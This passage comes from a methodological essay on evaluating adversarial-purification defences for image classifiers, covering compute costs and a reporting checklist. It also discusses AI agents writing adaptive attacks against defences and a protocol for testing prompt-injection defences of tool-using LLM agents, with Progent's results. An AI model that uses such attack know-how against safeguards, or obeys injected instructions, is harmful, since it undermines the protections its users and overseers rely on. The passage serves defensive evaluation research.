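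The lowest known accuracy also depends on how much attention an entry gets, because an entry that nobody attacks again keeps its AutoAttack score. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-tested existing ones.

The exclusions protect the comparison between eligible networks, because AutoAttack would overstate the robustness of a randomised purifier listed in the same table. But they also leave purifiers without a neutral public test, so the designers of purifiers choose the attack. In *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues also worry that the restrictions may "unnecessarily limit the development of robust models", and they leave open the possibility of loosening them. A separate list for purifiers would be better than adding them to a table built around AutoAttack. It could require a stated scoring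 rule and downloadable adversarial examples, and accept outside attacks as the present lists do.

### The cost of a full evaluation

The usual objection to stricter rules is that few groups have enough computing power to follow them. Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on workstations with three 12 GB graphics cards each. One experiment took 4.5 days for the energy-based purifier and nine days for DiffPure. Testing both defences under an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 limit would take 27 days if the experiments ran one after another, and repeating them with twice as many steps would take another 54.

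Some of the checks take much less time on a sample of the test set. Carlini and colleagues ask for a convergence plot on "at least a few inputs". An ordinary exact-gradient attack on DiffPure takes 18 minutes per picture, so running it with twice as many steps on 50 pictures would take about 30 hours.

Releasing the adversarial examples also saves other groups most of the work. For the energy-based purifier, re-scoring 510 saved examples at 27 seconds each takes under four hours, and the files take up about 6 MB. Anyone can then measure the perturbations or test the examples on another defence. Subtracting the original images from the adversarial examples would have exposed the coding error in the early attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". However, saved examples can't show that a better attack would fail.

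Shared gradient code saves researchers' time more than computing time. Kassis and colleagues released their code in DiffBreak, a toolkit that works with any classifier. However, one bug in a shared toolkit could affect many papers. Cinà and colleagues found that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Users should therefore still run gradient tests on shared toolkits.

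A smaller test set is enough to rank two defences when their robustness differs widely and both are attacked on the same pictures. At 18 minutes per picture, attacking 100 pictures takes 30 hours per defence. Suppose defence A survives on 25 pictures where B fails, and B survives on 5 where A fails. McNemar's test statistic is then 13.3, well above the significance threshold of 3.84. If the gap is one or two points, the evaluator should report that the order is undecided.

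Screening with a faster attack can also save time. A surrogate attack on DiffPure takes about 4 minutes per picture, or 34 hours for 510 pictures. If it breaks half of them, the exact attack on the remaining 255 takes about 77 hours. The total is 4.6 days, compared with 6.4 days for the exact attack on every picture. The evaluator must confirm the surrogate's successes on the full defence. Screening suits majority-vote scores better than average failure rates, because a stronger attack might raise the failure rate even on pictures the surrogate has already broken.

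These savings resolve much of the objection, but some of the computation comes from the defence itself. Natural supervision makes classification 407 times slower, and every attack step has to run that slower system. Designers who lack the compute for a strong attack on their own defence can still publish the defence, with a weaker claim about its robustness.

### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

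Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed package such as AutoAttack, but a weaker one against relying on an AI agent that can read a defence's code, guess where it is vulnerable, and write and revise an attack.

*AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether language models could break defences. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

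An evaluator can easily verify an agent's successes, without trusting its reasoning, by checking that each picture stays within the limit and purifying it again with fresh noise. Failed attempts are much harder to interpret, as they are with a human attacker. Agents could therefore do much of the work of rebuilding and attacking defences, and reviewers could use them to run a test that the designers don't control. The attacks would still take days to run on graphics cards.

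### Defences of language-model agents

Similar standards are starting to appear for language-model agents that use tools. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, propose a protocol for evaluating defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. These defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The protocol assumes the attacker knows the defence's policy and adapts to it. It measures attack success, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often the system asks the user for approval, and how much computation the defence adds. The researchers, who work for a security company, tried the protocol on one defence, Progent, with a small model. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%,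 and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The 2019 checklist treats an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one as a warning sign, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure may partly reflect a weak attack.

### A reporting checklist

The main requirements for evaluating a purification defence fit in eight lines. The right-hand column applies them to Du and colleagues' table comparing three purifiers under exact-gradient PGD on CIFAR-10, using details from the rest of their paper.

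| What to report | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Threat model, including how many attempts the attacker gets | limits and white-box access, but not the number of attempts |
| The defence as its users would run it | yes for the diffusion purifiers; the energy-based one has a new activation function and new weights |
| Gradient method, and a test of it | exact gradient, which agreed with ordinary backpropagation |
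| Steps, step size, random runs, and a convergence test | 100 steps of 2/255 with 20 runs; a loss curve for one picture |
| Different kinds of attack, with the strongest counted on each picture | BPDA and APGD, scored separately; no black-box attack |
| Scoring rule, with clean accuracy under the same rule | yes, for 1 and 50 purifications |
| Number of pictures, error margins and paired counts | the same 510 pictures throughout; no margins or paired counts |
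| Code, trained networks and finished adversarial examples | a link to code; saved examples, but no link to them |

Some of these gaps would take little work to fill. With 50 purifications, DiffPure labelled 213 of the 510 pictures correctly under PGD and 218 under APGD. The number it labelled correctly under both attacks is at most 213 and could be much lower. Checking the saved examples would give the exact number without running another attack. The paper's text also swaps the two scores, giving 42.75% for PGD and 41.76% for APGD. Readers can catch the mistake because the tables name the attack used for each result.

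The changed energy-based network is a more serious problem because that purifier's last-place ranking depends on it. The evidence for DiffPure's lead over the DDPM purifier mainly lacks the paired counts.
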